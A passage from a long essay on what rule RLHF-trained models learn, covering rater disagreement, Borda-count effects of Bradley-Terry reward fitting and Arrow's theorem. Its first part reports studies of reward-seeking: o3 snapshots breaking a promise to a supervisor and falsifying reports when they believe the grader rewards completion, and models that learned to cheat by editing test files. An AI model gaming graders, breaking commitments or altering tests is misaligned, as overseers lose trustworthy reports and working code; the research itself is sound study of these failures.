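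The reversal is needed because, when earlier documents described only one party's preference, models assumed that the others shared it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must want to obey EU law, and adopted the style. When two parties want opposite things, the model has to choose between them. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, the users and the leadership respectively. On short programming tasks the method identified the right party each time, but on three other sets of tasks the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

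They then applied the method to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, taken during reinforcement learning and before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose as training went on. Its choices between users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little.

Quotation marks have no moral significance, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could then finish the task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

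| Snapshot of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty | Told the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot broke the promise at close to this 87% rate before it had learned from any invented documents, so the belief that honesty earns reward changed its behaviour far more than the opposite belief did. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a report, showed the same pattern. In one transcript the researchers selected as an example, the model recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would only run the tests, made the promise and used the tool.

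Good behaviour alone would not have revealed the difference between the two snapshots, because a model that is honest to get reward and one that is honest because its developers want honesty act alike as long as honesty earns reward. Baum and colleagues' argument about norms as prices starts from the same point.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks scored by automatic tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. In the version of the quotation-mark experiment about how to write loops, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the one that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

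These results come mostly from short programming tasks, and the trend over time comes from a single training run. Training on invented documents may also have changed the models in ways that nobody measured. Højmark and colleagues expect that a model trained by RLHF to chat might be most aware of reward in conversations, which they did not test. There are signs that o3 isn't the only model that behaves this way. They cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 had internal signs of thinking about a grader in around 5% of sampled training episodes, although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one.

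A reward-seeking model applies what it has learned to situations in which nobody has yet rewarded it, and it can be mistaken, for instance about what the grader will reward or whether there is a grader at all. Wittgenstein's pupil, who was taught to add 2 but wrote 1004 after 1000, was also consistent and confident, and he could make mistakes by his own rule. Consistency shows that a learner has some standard, but the teacher still has to ask whether it is the one she was teaching.

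### When all the raters are wrong

If ratings fit several standards, something else has to determine which one counts. One candidate is the community's agreement. A model that names the Great Wall would then be correct if the relevant community agrees with it. If that community is the raters, their mistake becomes the standard, and the model cannot be wrong to copy it.

A defender of the community account can appeal to a larger community. People who believe the Great Wall is visible from the Moon would say so in a survey, but most would give up the belief after a short calculation. The Wall is several metres wide and the Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away, so seeing the Wall from there would be like seeing a human hair from several kilometres away. The practice of measuring and calculating determined this result before anyone worked it out. This reply succeeds, but only because the practice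 includes methods that can overturn what its members agree on.

Another candidate is what training selected for. The philosopher Ruth Millikan developed this idea for living things and used it to answer Kripke's sceptic in a 1990 paper, *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke–Wittgenstein Paradox*. A male hoverfly that sees a female turns by an angle that depends on how her image moves across his eye. His past turns fit endlessly many rules, including some that would have him fly the other way tomorrow. For Millikan, he has the biological purpose of conforming to the rule that explains why his ancestors caught females and left offspring. A fly that breaks this rule has therefore made an error, even if no fly has any idea of the rule.

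Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that training can give a language model's internal states the function of carrying information about the world, and that RLHF can do this when raters prefer factually accurate answers. A model that says something false would then be malfunctioning, like a heart that fails to pump.

This explanation works well for questions that raters usually get right. Each answer was rewarded because raters approved of it, but they approved because it was accurate. Similarly, hearts spread through reproduction, although their function is to pump blood. The explanation fails on the Great Wall question, where accuracy played no part in the raters' approval and training selected the answer because it agreed with their belief. A supporter can reply that training selected a general ability to track facts, which failed in this case. That is reasonable if raters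 rarely make mistakes. But if they are wrong about most questions in some field, such as a specialised branch of medicine, it's hard to see why the function of the model's answers there should be accuracy.

The models that learned to edit test files are a worse problem for this answer. Training rewarded the edits, so the models were working properly by the standard of what training selected. To call this cheating, we have to appeal to what the designers meant the tests to measure. We often judge artefacts this way, since a clock's purpose comes from its maker. But then the standard comes from the designers' purposes rather than the history of selection.

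The remaining answer is that nothing fixes the standard. Kripke's sceptic would say that no fact about the model determines whether it was trying to be accurate or to please. When it names the Wall, it neither follows nor breaks a rule of its own. People can still call the answer false by the standards of astronomy, so this view is less destructive than it seems. It also fits a plain description of RLHF, in which training adjusts probabilities and people evaluate the result.

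The early and late snapshots of o3 responded very differently to the same beliefs about the grader, and a developer would want to know which one she had before giving it access to her files. The sceptic can say that the snapshots differ in their dispositions, which is all the developer needs to know to predict what the model will do. He denies only that this difference shows what the model should have done by its own standard.

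The wider practice, with its methods of checking, makes the Wall answer false, and the model gives that answer because of what its training rewarded. These explanations conflict only if we expect training to set the standard for a correct answer as well as produce the behaviour.

### Approval and independent checks

If checks can overturn what raters agree on, developers should care whether a model's feedback includes them. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, argues that approval and independent checks correct different things. Approval is a fact about a group of people, and RLHF can make a model track that fact very accurately. Reynolds describes sycophancy as accurately tracking the wrong target.

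His argument concerns a model together with whatever records, tools and reviewers it has for a given task. He says that such an arrangement has *corrective control* over a subject only if it can detect and repair a new error there. This requires five things:

1. Information about the subject has to reach the arrangement.
2. The arrangement has to be able to notice a mismatch between that information and its answer.
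3. The check must not simply repeat the mistake that produced the answer.
4. The mismatch has to be specific enough to show what needs changing.
5. The arrangement has to be able to make the change in time.

Reynolds gives the example of a thermometer connected to a monitor that checks it against a separate standard. If the monitor correctly reports that the thermometer has drifted and everyone ignores the report, the first four requirements are met but nothing gets corrected.

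The raters in the Great Wall case fail the third requirement. They learned the story in the same way as the people whose writing the model learned from, so they are not an independent check on its answer. A rater who does the calculation, or looks up what astronauts have reported, meets the requirement. A person with a reference book can be an independent check, and tests may be a poor one if the model that wrote them also wrote the program, so the distinction is not simply between human feedback and automatic checking.

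Models can also satisfy independent checks without doing what the checks are meant to ensure. A program can pass every test and still be useless, and Redwood's models passed by changing the tests. Reynolds acknowledges that tests can be incomplete and that a checker can share the model's errors. He also points out that a checker used in training corrects the model only during training. A model that learned arithmetic with a checker's help can't find out whether a figure it produces later is right unless it can use a calculator or ask a person.

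Reynolds expects RLHF to improve how well answers suit a conversation before it improves their accuracy, and expects accuracy to improve mostly where raters have evidence about the facts. Asking a model the same question many times should help it to be coherent, and giving it a search engine should help where records exist, but not where the answer needs a new measurement. He has not tested these predictions, and he accepts that a simpler account could make many of the same ones, since on any theory models should do better with more relevant information. His account would prove its worth if it predicted which *new* combination of task and check would help. Wen's results and the GPT-4o episode fit it, but both happened before he published it.

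### Testing for the wrong rule

A developer who wants to know which standard a model has learned could test it on cases where the candidate standards give different answers, as Wittgenstein's teacher did by accident when he asked for the numbers after 1000. In October 2026, Barman and colleagues proposed tests of this kind, based on the rival to addition that Kripke's sceptic proposes. They argue that a model's score on an ordinary benchmark shows only that it has given acceptable answers to a somewhat longer list of questions than before. They also note that a speaker takes part in a continuing practice in which others can object to what she does next, whereas a benchmark is a fixed record of past judgements.

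One proposed test is whether a model can state a general rule and then apply it. One experiment used 214 pairs of school mathematics problems. In one pair, the first problem is about a woman who gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. The model has to turn this into a formula, (*a* − *b* − *c*) × *d*, and then use its own formula to solve the second problem, about a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the rest at $17 each.

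Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B solved the second problem directly at almost the same rate, 91.6% and 90.2%. When they had to use formulas they had written, the larger model scored 86.9% and the smaller one 72.0%. With the same formulas but much larger or more awkward numbers, the scores fell to 43.5% and 30.4%. Of the 191 problems for which the larger model had written the right formula, it applied the formula correctly to 181 with ordinary numbers but only 90 with the awkward ones.

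Another experiment gave models an explicit procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked them to write out every step. With five-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right, but it carried out the procedure correctly in only 24 of those 90. In the other 66, its answers conformed to the rule even though it hadn't followed the steps, a difference that a list of correct answers would not show. With 35-digit numbers, it got 39% of the sums right.

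Someone adding 35-digit numbers by hand would make mistakes too, and we would not conclude that she meant quus. Barman and colleagues reply that a person who has the rule should get gradually worse as the numbers grow, from tiredness or lack of paper. They find that the models' accuracy instead collapses suddenly beyond the lengths in their training. This is a fair test of the difference, but weaker evidence about current systems, because the ten models are open ones well behind the leading systems of late 2026. Barman and colleagues also accept that tools or training on the steps themselves may extend what models can do.

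The sceptic could also easily dismiss a pass, because any test has finitely many questions and some strange rule will fit all the answers. Barman and colleagues raise this objection to other people's tests, and it applies to theirs too. But a teacher only has to exclude the strange rules that a learner might actually have picked up, and a model trained on approval might very well have picked up "say what the raters would like".

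Barman and colleagues chose arithmetic because everyone can work out the right answer to a sum of any length without consulting the model or its trainers. Researchers could test for approval-seeking in a similar way by keeping out of training some questions that most raters get wrong but specialists can settle, then checking whether the model sides with the specialists. Højmark's experiment does something close to this by changing the model's beliefs about its judge. The method needs a standard that does not depend on the raters. Such a standard exists for sums and for the Great Wall, but it is much harder to find for the tone of a condolence letter or the fairness of a summary of a political dispute.

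## What does a model learn when raters disagree?

Someone shows a chatbot a poem he has written and asks what it thinks. Answer A says the poem is weak and explains why, answer B mentions the same faults gently, and answer C only praises the poem. Three raters value frankness and rank the answers A, B, C, while two dislike bluntness and rank them B, C, A. None of the raters has made a mistake, and each could explain her ranking. Each rater compares every pair of answers, which gives 15 choices, and engineers fit one reward model to all 15.

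| Pair | Raters who prefer the first answer | The fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 3 of 5 (60%) | 42% |
| A or C | 3 of 5 (60%) | 78% |
| B or C | 5 of 5 (100%) | 82% |

A beats both B and C by 3 to 2. But over all the comparisons B has 7 wins, A has 6 and C has 2, and the fitted rewards follow these totals. The Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the gap between two rewards into a predicted chance of preference, fits the choices best when the rewards are about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. The learned order is B, A, C, which no rater holds.

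The formula gives each answer one number, and no three numbers can reproduce these choices. To predict 60% for A over both B and C, the model would have to place A equally far above each, which would give B and C the same reward. Yet all five raters prefer B to C. The best fit gets every percentage wrong but matches each answer's total. For example, A's predicted shares of 42% and 78% add up to 120%, the same as its two real shares of 60%. Because an answer with a higher reward always has a higher predicted total, the rewards rank the answers by total wins.

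Ranking options by their total pairwise wins is called the *Borda count*, after the 18th-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. Voters usually do this by giving points. If each rater gives 2 points to her favourite answer, 1 to the next and none to the last, B again gets 7, A 6 and C 2.

Reinforcement learning then widens B's small lead by an amount that depends on β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the starting model gives the three answers equally often, the trained model gives B about 51% of the time and A about 38% when β is 1. When β is 0.1, it gives B about 96% of the time.

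There is a good case for B. Nobody ranks it last, whereas two raters rank A last, below even empty praise. Halpern, Micha and colleagues survey research on how training combines people's judgements in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026). They write that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over answers with narrower but stronger support. They also give the usual criticism that the method can favour bland answers over distinctive ones.

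C's influence is harder to defend. If nobody had written C, the raters would have compared only A and B, and A's reward would have been about 0.41 higher than B's. B overtakes A only because the raters also saw C, which all five like less than B. The two raters who put C between B and A may have done so because they strongly dislike A, which would make C useful evidence. But a rater might also put C there because she dislikes both A and C and hardly distinguishes them.

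The ranking B, A, C is a compromise, and a compromise can become a rule. A parliament often passes a law that none of its members would have written, and judges then apply it and citizens complain when someone breaks it. But the raters never see their compromise. If they did, all five would object to it, three because it puts B above A and two because it puts A above C.

### The Borda result

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that Bradley-Terry fitting ranks answers by Borda count, which is the average chance that a rater prefers an answer to another picked at random. This holds whatever hidden context causes raters to disagree, such as who the rater was, what mood she was in, or which instructions she had.

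The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, an equal chance of comparing any two answers, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. No real training run meets all three assumptions. Halpern and colleagues trace the mathematics to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on calculating tournament results.

Engineers often treat disagreement as error around a shared standard. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the usual method assumes that pooling the choices of raters who disagree recovers "the true signal". Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooling can work. If hidden context adds the same kind of random error to every answer, as when tired raters make random slips, the learned order matches the order of the raters' average valuations.

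It fails when hidden context matters more for some answers than for others. In their example, a company uses customer feedback to train a chatbot that advises American school pupils on applying to college. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help students from low-income families, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less often. Most users gain slightly, but the few who need a grant to afford college may lose a great deal.

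Better fitting would not solve this, because comparisons don't record how much a rater cares. Suppose every rater values one answer at 0. If half of them value a second answer at 3 and the other half at −1, its average value is 1. If the two halves value it at 1 and −3 instead, its average value is −1. The raters split evenly between the answers in both cases, so no method based only on their choices can determine which answer they value more on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't think intense preferences should always count for more, since catering to the people with the most extreme ones could be quite dangerous.

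### Predicting a range of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues address the problem by predicting a distribution of rewards for each answer instead of a single number. In one version, the reward model assigns a probability to each of ten evenly spaced rewards. The predicted chance that a rater prefers one answer to another is the chance that a reward drawn from the first answer's distribution is higher than one drawn from the second's. The spread in these distributions would remain even with unlimited comparisons.

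They tested this on a dataset from Anthropic, in which raters had judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. At first, reward models trained on both parts performed well. The prompts in the harmlessness part were mostly attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so the models learned to infer the raters' standard from the prompt and apply it. To remove this clue, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite standard.

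They then fine-tuned a small Llama 2 model on different parts of the data and tested it on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into doing harm. Each pair had one safe answer and one harmful one.

| Training data and type of reward | Scored the harmful answer higher | Agreed with the raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, single reward | 52.4% | 72.6% |
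| Harmlessness, single reward | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single reward | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, distribution, average used | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, distribution, low end used | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting the distribution alone made results slightly worse. They improved when each answer was scored by the low end of its range, the reward it falls below only 1% of the time. One jailbreak prompt asked for a Wikipedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The article was both helpful and harmful, so its range was wide and its low end fell below that of a polite refusal. A simpler version that predicts only an average and a spread improved less, from 30.5% to 20.3%.

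These figures show which answers a reward model scores higher, not how a chatbot trained on it would behave. The distributions seem to reveal hidden context without any labels for it. In the simpler version, the answers themselves explained 0.89 of the variation in reward for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined.

For the five raters of the poem, the low end would again favour B, because at least one rater ranks A last and none ranks B last. The result is still a compromise, but a more cautious one. That caution is sensible when raters disagree about helping someone destroy a road sign, but the same calculation would penalise frank criticism or an unwelcome fact because a minority dislikes it. A developer can instead use the distributions to find the answers that divide raters, but the distributions do not record who is on which side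 or why.

### Which answers the raters compare

The Borda theorem assumes that all pairs of answers are equally likely to be compared, but in practice raters compare whatever answers the engineers sample from a model. Halpern and colleagues point out that an answer's Borda score depends on which answers are in this sample.

The five raters prefer A to B by 3 to 2. All five prefer B to C, but only three prefer A to C, so comparisons with C raise B's fitted reward relative to A's. The fitted reward ranks B first if C makes up more than a fifth of the sampled answers, and A first if it makes up less. With the same raters, engineers who started with a flattering model would therefore end up rewarding gentle criticism, and engineers who started with a curt one would end up rewarding blunt criticism.

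Leaving pairs out has a similar effect. If the raters compared A with B and A with C but never B with C, the fitted rewards would rank A first and B and C equal, although all five raters prefer B to C. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) notes that the estimates can become unstable when few comparisons connect the options.

Language models also tend to produce the same answer in many wordings. If half the sampled answers are paraphrases of the same praise, C counts several times. Voting theorists call such options *clones*. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with people choosing a restaurant by a simple vote for their favourite. The Chinese restaurant has 52% support and the Indian one 48%. But if someone lists the Chinese restaurant's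 two floors separately, each floor gets 26% and the Indian restaurant wins.

Ariel Procaccia and others have proposed giving less weight to answers that are close to many others, so that ten paraphrases together count about as much as one answer. They proved that this keeps the rewards stable when someone adds near-duplicates. As Halpern and colleagues note, engineers still have to decide how to measure the distance between answers. Blunt and gentle versions of the same criticism are close together if distance is measured by content, but far apart if it is measured by tone, which is what the five raters disagree about.

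### What Arrow's theorem implies

Conitzer and colleagues, whose paper grew out of a 2023 workshop in Berkeley, argue that AI developers should learn from *social choice theory*, the study of how groups combine individual preferences into decisions. It bears on who should give feedback and in what form, as well as on how to combine it. The paper is a proposal and reports no experiments, but it gives an example of how much the method of combining matters. Suppose 23 raters rank three answers as follows:

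| Raters | Order |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The Borda count puts C first, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places, removes C and then makes A the winner by 12 to 11. Majority votes on each pair produce a cycle, since A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. A method called ranked pairs breaks the cycle by ignoring the narrowest majority, which puts B first. Each answer wins under one reasonable method, and a developer who fits a reward model in the usual way has chosen the Borda count, perhaps without knowing it.

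The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this difficulty has no perfect solution. He considered methods for turning individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking, and required four things of them:

1. The method works for any combination of individual rankings.
2. It always gives a complete order without cycles.
3. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
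4. The group's order of two options depends only on how the individuals order those two.

Only a dictatorship, in which the group prefers one option to another whenever one particular person does, satisfies all four requirements. Bradley-Terry fitting avoids dictatorship by breaking the fourth requirement, which is why C could change the order of A and B in the poem example.

The theorem implies that engineers will never find a way of fitting one reward to everyone's rankings that meets all four requirements. It does not imply that combining preferences is pointless or that all methods are equally bad. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that one should relax the fourth requirement, which leaves many methods to choose from. One can also relax the first. If raters place answers on a single scale, say from harsh to flattering, and like an answer less the further it is from their favourite, majority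 voting among an odd number of raters never produces a cycle. Duncan Black proved this in 1948, and the five raters of the poem fit the pattern. But real answers usually differ in several ways at once. The theorem also does not rule out keeping several orders instead of one.

Real reward models can fail even the third requirement, unanimity. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Luise Ge and others that this can happen in reward models that score an answer by adding up weighted features. All the scores depend on the same few weights, so adjusting a weight to fit one comparison also changes the others. In some cases, the best overall fit ranks two answers in the opposite order from every rater. Later work extended the result to more complex reward models. The proofs show that such cases exist, but not that they are common.

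Raters can also vote strategically, choosing an answer to outweigh other raters instead of assessing the two answers. If the three who prefer A falsely say that they like C better than B, the wins become 6 for A, 5 for C and 4 for B, so A comes first. Conitzer and colleagues note that every reasonable voting method sometimes gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. A rater paid by the task may not care enough to try, but some participants in Treiman and colleagues' research overrode their own view to instil a norm.

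### Other voting rules in training

Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent developers collect several judgements on each pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice. The fitted rewards then follow the *Copeland* rule instead of the Borda count, ranking answers by how many rivals they beat in a majority vote. For the five raters, A beats two rivals, B beats one and C beats none, so the learned order becomes A, B, C.

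An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, build such rules into the training formula. Training improves a model in small steps, so it needs a measure of error that changes smoothly. A majority vote flips suddenly, so they give smooth approximations to the Copeland rule and to the *Kemeny* rule, which picks the order that contradicts the fewest individual choices. In the poem example, the order A, B, C contradicts 4 of the 15 choices and B, A, C contradicts 5, so Kemeny also favours A, B, C. The paper's proofs concern the best possible fit, and its experiments used synthetic data. Both rules still break Arrow's fourth requirement.

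These methods can teach the model an order that somebody holds. Three of the five raters would recognise A, B, C as their own order and could use it to correct the model. The other two had no effect on the order, and their choices are treated as if they were errors. With the 23 raters, the Copeland rule gives no order, because each answer beats exactly one rival.

*Nash learning from human feedback* drops the single reward. Engineers train the policy directly on predicted preferences to find a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a vote. If there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model and one answer beats every other, as A does with the five raters, the policy always gives that answer. If the majorities form a cycle, the policy varies its answers. For the 23 raters, it would give B 7 times in 11, A 3 times in 11 and C, the Borda winner, once in 11.

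Halpern and colleagues report theoretical evidence for Nash learning. If raters choose by the Bradley-Terry formula and each contributes one comparison, no method can guarantee a smaller worst-case loss in the raters' overall satisfaction, apart from minor terms. When raters reliably pick the answer they value more, the worst case for ordinary reward learning is at least about twice as bad. Worst-case results are weak evidence about typical performance, though.

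When a policy varies its answers in this way, each answer may follow some group's standard, but which standard it follows is random. A user who asks twice may get blunt criticism and then gentle criticism. The policy has learned neither a rule nor a compromise in the ordinary sense. Halpern and colleagues describe the mixture as a record of unresolved disagreement. Such variation suits a request for story ideas much better than a request for a ruling.

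### A reward for each group or person

A developer can also fit separate rewards to raters who disagree. If engineers knew which raters valued frankness, they could fit one reward to those three and another to the other two. Each reward would match its raters exactly and represent a rule they hold.

*AllotNet* (2026) takes this approach to moral judgements about who should receive humanitarian aid. It warns that a single reward fitted to judgements from many cultures "could return a rule none of them holds", as happened with the poem. It fits several sets of weights, and another component uses known facts about the context to determine how much each set counts. The researchers checked it on a synthetic population whose preferences they had set themselves. This tests the method well but cannot show that real cultures divide so neatly.

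Groups are also crude, since two people from the same country may disagree about bluntness more than two from different countries. Some researchers therefore fit a separate reward function to each person. No single rater makes enough comparisons to train a whole reward model, so *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) fits a small number of shared reward functions and gives each rater her own weights on them. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether a model can infer a new person's reward function from a few of her choices.

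Both approaches require knowing which choices came from the same person, which a dataset of anonymous comparisons does not record. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A, while a second pair of raters ranks them B, A, C and C, A, B. Each pair splits evenly on every comparison. But the natural compromise is B for the first pair and A for the second, because those are the answers both raters put in the middle. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the types of rater behind them, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. Halpern and colleagues describe models in which two comparisons per person are enough, though only under certain assumptions about how people's preferences vary.

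Even without knowing which rater made each choice, engineers can look for a set of reward functions that would explain the pooled choices. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) fits a small set whose combined choices match the observed percentages. In the poem example, only one mixture of orders fits, with 60% for A, B, C and 40% for B, C, A, so the method could recover both standards exactly. In the example with the two pairs of raters, more than one mixture fits, so the method could not identify the right one.

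Engineers with several rewards still have to decide which one applies. Halpern and colleagues list options such as showing the user several answers, choosing the reward that best fits the user's stated preferences, or picking one at random. Conitzer and colleagues compare building separate AI systems to a dinner party splitting between two restaurants. They add that a split is not always possible, since a national government may need one system for all its citizens, and that separate systems might conflict.

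Fitting a separate reward to each person comes closest to preserving what every rater thinks, but it is also the approach most prone to sycophancy. A reward fitted to someone who believes the Great Wall is visible from the Moon will favour the answer that says so, and no other rater's choices count against it. Halpern and colleagues mention related calls to limit personalisation because it may narrow what people read and reinforce what they already think. Personal rewards are easier to defend for an answer's tone than for its facts.

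### Juries of simulated raters

Conitzer and colleagues propose adding an explicit vote to the procedure. In the simplest version, several people rank the same answers, and a chosen voting method combines their rankings before the reward model learns from them. Asking several people about every prompt would be expensive, so another version trains a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer. Engineers then use this model to simulate a jury that represents the people the system affects, and combine the jury's ratings. The simulated jury could also vote while the chatbot is in use, choosing which of many candidate answers the user sees.

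The advantage is that people can see who is on the jury and which voting method it uses, and can change either without collecting new feedback. With ordinary pooling, the mix of raters depends on whom the company happened to hire.

There is reason to doubt that simulated jurors judge as real people would. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) gave language models examples of a person's past judgements and had them predict that person's new ones. The predictions were much better than chance, but not significantly better than predicting each person's most frequent verdict every time. That simpler method ignores the answers being judged, so we learn nothing from it about a person's standard. If simulated jurors do no better, a jury of them may have the right mixture of characteristics without representing anyone's judgement.

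Even if the jurors were accurate, the voting method would still decide between a rule and a compromise. A jury of the five raters would choose B by Borda count and A by majority vote. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that methods designed for diversity can still make a single answer the target when several were acceptable. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that a jury could choose several answers, which the chatbot would present as a list.

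They also mention that majority votes on connected questions can contradict one another. Suppose three jurors agree that a magazine should publish a poem if and only if it is both original and well written. One thinks a particular poem is both, one thinks it is original but badly written, and one thinks it is well written but unoriginal. The jury votes 2 to 1 that the poem is original, 2 to 1 that it is well written, and 2 to 1 against publishing it. Each juror has applied the rule correctly, but the majority verdicts together break it, so a model that learned those verdicts would learn to break it too.

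## Does disagreement among raters mean that there is no rule?

Two people who disagree about whether a film is too long still agree about a lot. They agree that it lasts three hours, they know roughly what films are for, and each understands the other's view. In Wittgenstein's terms, they disagree in opinions but agree in form of life. Disagreement among raters may be of this kind, in which case they can still share a standard for good answers.

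But Wittgenstein also thinks that a shared language requires some agreement in judgements. In remarks written mostly in 1948 and 1949, which early editions of the *Philosophical Investigations* printed as a second part, he imagines one man calling a flower red, another calling it blue, and the two going on like this with other things. He asks what right we would have to call their words colour words, and adds that this is a matter of degree. Similarly, wrong moves in mathematics can only be exceptions, because if everyone usually made them, people would no longer be playing the game in which they are wrong. Raters who agreed about almost nothing would therefore have no common standard, but raters who agreed about most answers could have one and still disagree about the rest.

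We cannot tell from the phrase "form of life" how much agreement is enough. Hacker points out that it occurs only three times in the main part of the book, and readers dispute whether it means something all human beings share or the ways of a particular culture. A rater in Texas and a rater in Manila share a form of life on the first reading, but perhaps not on the second. It is more useful to look at what raters disagree about.

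### Why raters choose different answers

Most published preference datasets give one pooled verdict for each pair of answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual judgements behind two of them. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored both answers from 1 to 5 in each of about 12,000 pairs. The researchers counted a pair as divided if raters preferred different answers and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. By this measure, 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs were divided. Raters had strong preferences on both sides in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

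They then read samples of the divided pairs and recorded why the raters might have differed.

| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| How much the user already knows | 10% | 10% |
| An unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Refusing on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
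| Refusing for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because the disagreement over a pair can have several causes. The percentages are rough, since the three researchers who assigned the causes agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2).

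These causes have different implications for whether the raters share a rule. One HelpSteer2 prompt asked for an algorithm to solve a number theory problem, and one answer offered the Sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for finding prime numbers. A rater who preferred that answer probably made a slip. She would change her mind if someone showed her the mathematics, so this kind of disagreement presupposes a rule. But not every disagreement about errors comes from a slip, because two raters can notice the same error and differ about how much it matters.

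Another prompt said "Pretend you are a postgresql server", a database program. One answer introduced itself as a server, and the other displayed a command prompt, as a real server does, and waited for a command. Raters could agree that an answer should do what the user wants, and apply that standard correctly, but prefer different answers because they read the request differently. The user could end the disagreement by adding a sentence to clarify the request. Raters could also disagree about an explanation of Schrödinger's cat if the user doesn't say whether it is for a physics student or a curious child, who need different explanations.

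Someone else asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and got one answer of 356 words and another of 53. A rater can prefer the short one without thinking that her colleagues are wrong to prefer the long one. This is a difference of taste, and there is no rule for choosing between them. All the raters would still reject an answer on an unrelated subject, such as bicycles.

It is harder to tell why raters disagree about refusals, because different reasons can lead to the same choices in the data. One user asked what ideas to include in a video game about overthrowing the US government, and one model refused while the other was enthusiastic. Raters who disagreed about these responses may have had different standards, with some putting caution first and others helpfulness. Or they may all have thought that a chatbot should refuse to assist real violence, but disagreed about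 whether a game is close enough to real violence for that rule to apply. In that case they shared a standard and disagreed about how to apply it, which they could not do unless they meant roughly the same thing by it.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than mistakes, and they are right that engineers should stop treating disagreement as noise. But "individual preferences" is too broad a category. When raters disagree because a request is unclear, their disagreement does not show what they like, and a dispute about whether a game is dangerous is a different kind of dispute from one about bullet points.

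### Do reward models notice the split?

A reward model that had learned about these divisions would give divided pairs nearly equal scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict HelpSteer2's pooled scores. On average, it scored the preferred answer 1.57 points higher when raters agreed, and it still scored one answer 1.34 points higher when raters strongly preferred opposite answers. The gap was smaller, at 0.86 points, when most raters had called the pair a tie.

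The researchers also tested whether the size of the gap between two rewards could identify divided pairs. They measured the chance that a model would pick out the divided pair when given one divided pair and one agreed pair, so guessing would score 0.5. Models that give each answer a single reward scored between 0.40 and 0.49, even when trained on every rater's choice instead of the majority's. Models that predict a range of rewards did modestly better, scoring 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2, and were about as good as the others at predicting which answer raters would choose. But they predict only that raters will differ, not why, so engineers who use them may not be able to tell a moral dispute from a vague question.

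Models that judge answers in place of people are no more hesitant when people disagree. On MultiPref, an AI judge named a winner for 73.8% of the pairs that divided raters and 73.1% of the pairs they agreed on. In a separate benchmark, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found six unclear requests where one of the competing models had asked the user to clarify, and that model lost five times. Six cases are very few, but asking is the obvious thing to do when people disagree because a detail is missing.

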